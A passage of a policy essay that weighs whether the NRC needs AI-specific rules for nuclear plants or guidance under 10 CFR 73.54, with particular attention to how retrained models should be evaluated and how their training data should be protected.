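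A good argument for this view is that a rule about functions, unlike one about autoencoders, does not go out of date when designers switch to another kind of model. Learned components also share most of their weaknesses with the networks and databases around them, which the existing rule already covers. In the retraining case, a broad reading of 73.54 covers almost everything an attacker might alter.

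Stephen Saunders, a communications analyst, holds the opposite view. In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, he calls it a "fundamental category error" to regulate AI as though it were just another software component. He argues that safety-critical AI needs its own regulation because AI learns, changes and fails differently from conventional software. He takes the NRC's research on validating adaptive systems as an implicit admission of this. That inference is weak, because an agency may study a technology to apply its existing rules properly. An earlier Fierce Network opinion piece, *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, objects that the NRC calls its rules sufficient while admitting that it has none specifically for AI. Those two positions are compatible, because general rules can cover AI without mentioning it.

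Saunders is more persuasive about how AI changes differently from other software. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour without producing any new code for a reviewer to read. 10 CFR 73.54 is least helpful here because it requires an evaluation but sets no standard for one.

Several specialists take positions between these two. Zhang, whose layered detector was mentioned earlier, recommends "different requirements for different applications". Zhang would let machine learning assist with security but not make decisions or control systems, and wants strong failsafes with staff trained to use them. An autonomous control system would clearly break the limit on decisions and control, though Zhang was describing tools for detecting attacks, not proposing a law for reactors.

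Charlie Nickerson, a nuclear cybersecurity specialist at Idaho National Laboratory, thinks existing regulations "were designed for a different era". Lusk (2026), in *How Hollywood-Style “Break in” Rooms Are Securing the Future of Nuclear*, quotes him as saying that checklists alone will not prepare operators for adversaries who adapt. He recommends better simulation, design, detection and training. He was discussing nuclear cybersecurity in general and did not call for separate rules on AI.

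Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also thinks the old security rules are outdated, but he draws a different conclusion. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, he presents the June proposal as a shift from prescriptive requirements to a focus on credible risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, opposes the proposal. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the group says the aim is to save reactor owners money and warns that the changes would weaken protection against terrorist attacks. The NRC does expect the industry to save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, though that estimate covers the whole proposal, from drug testing to guard training. The group's objection concerns security in general and does not depend on how plants use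 AI.

Flexible rules also need inspectors who understand machine learning well enough to judge whether an operator has adequately evaluated a retrained model, whereas a prescriptive requirement can be checked against a list. Saunders reports that the administration has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 positions. If the agency lost the few people who could make such judgements, models could in practice go unchecked under "technology-neutral" rules.

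The retraining case suggests that guidance on the existing law is more urgent than a separate law for AI. The NRC could state that retraining counts as a modification, and that the duty to protect data extends to training records wherever they are kept. It could also describe an acceptable evaluation, with protected reference records and a limit on how far the retrained model may differ from the previous one, and ask operators to keep earlier versions and their data. A regulatory guide could cover all of this without an amendment to 73.54. A guide would not help with learned components outside the rule's scope, such as a controller whose worst failure is a long and expensive shutdown. To cover those, the NRC would have to decide that its role includes keeping reactors running.
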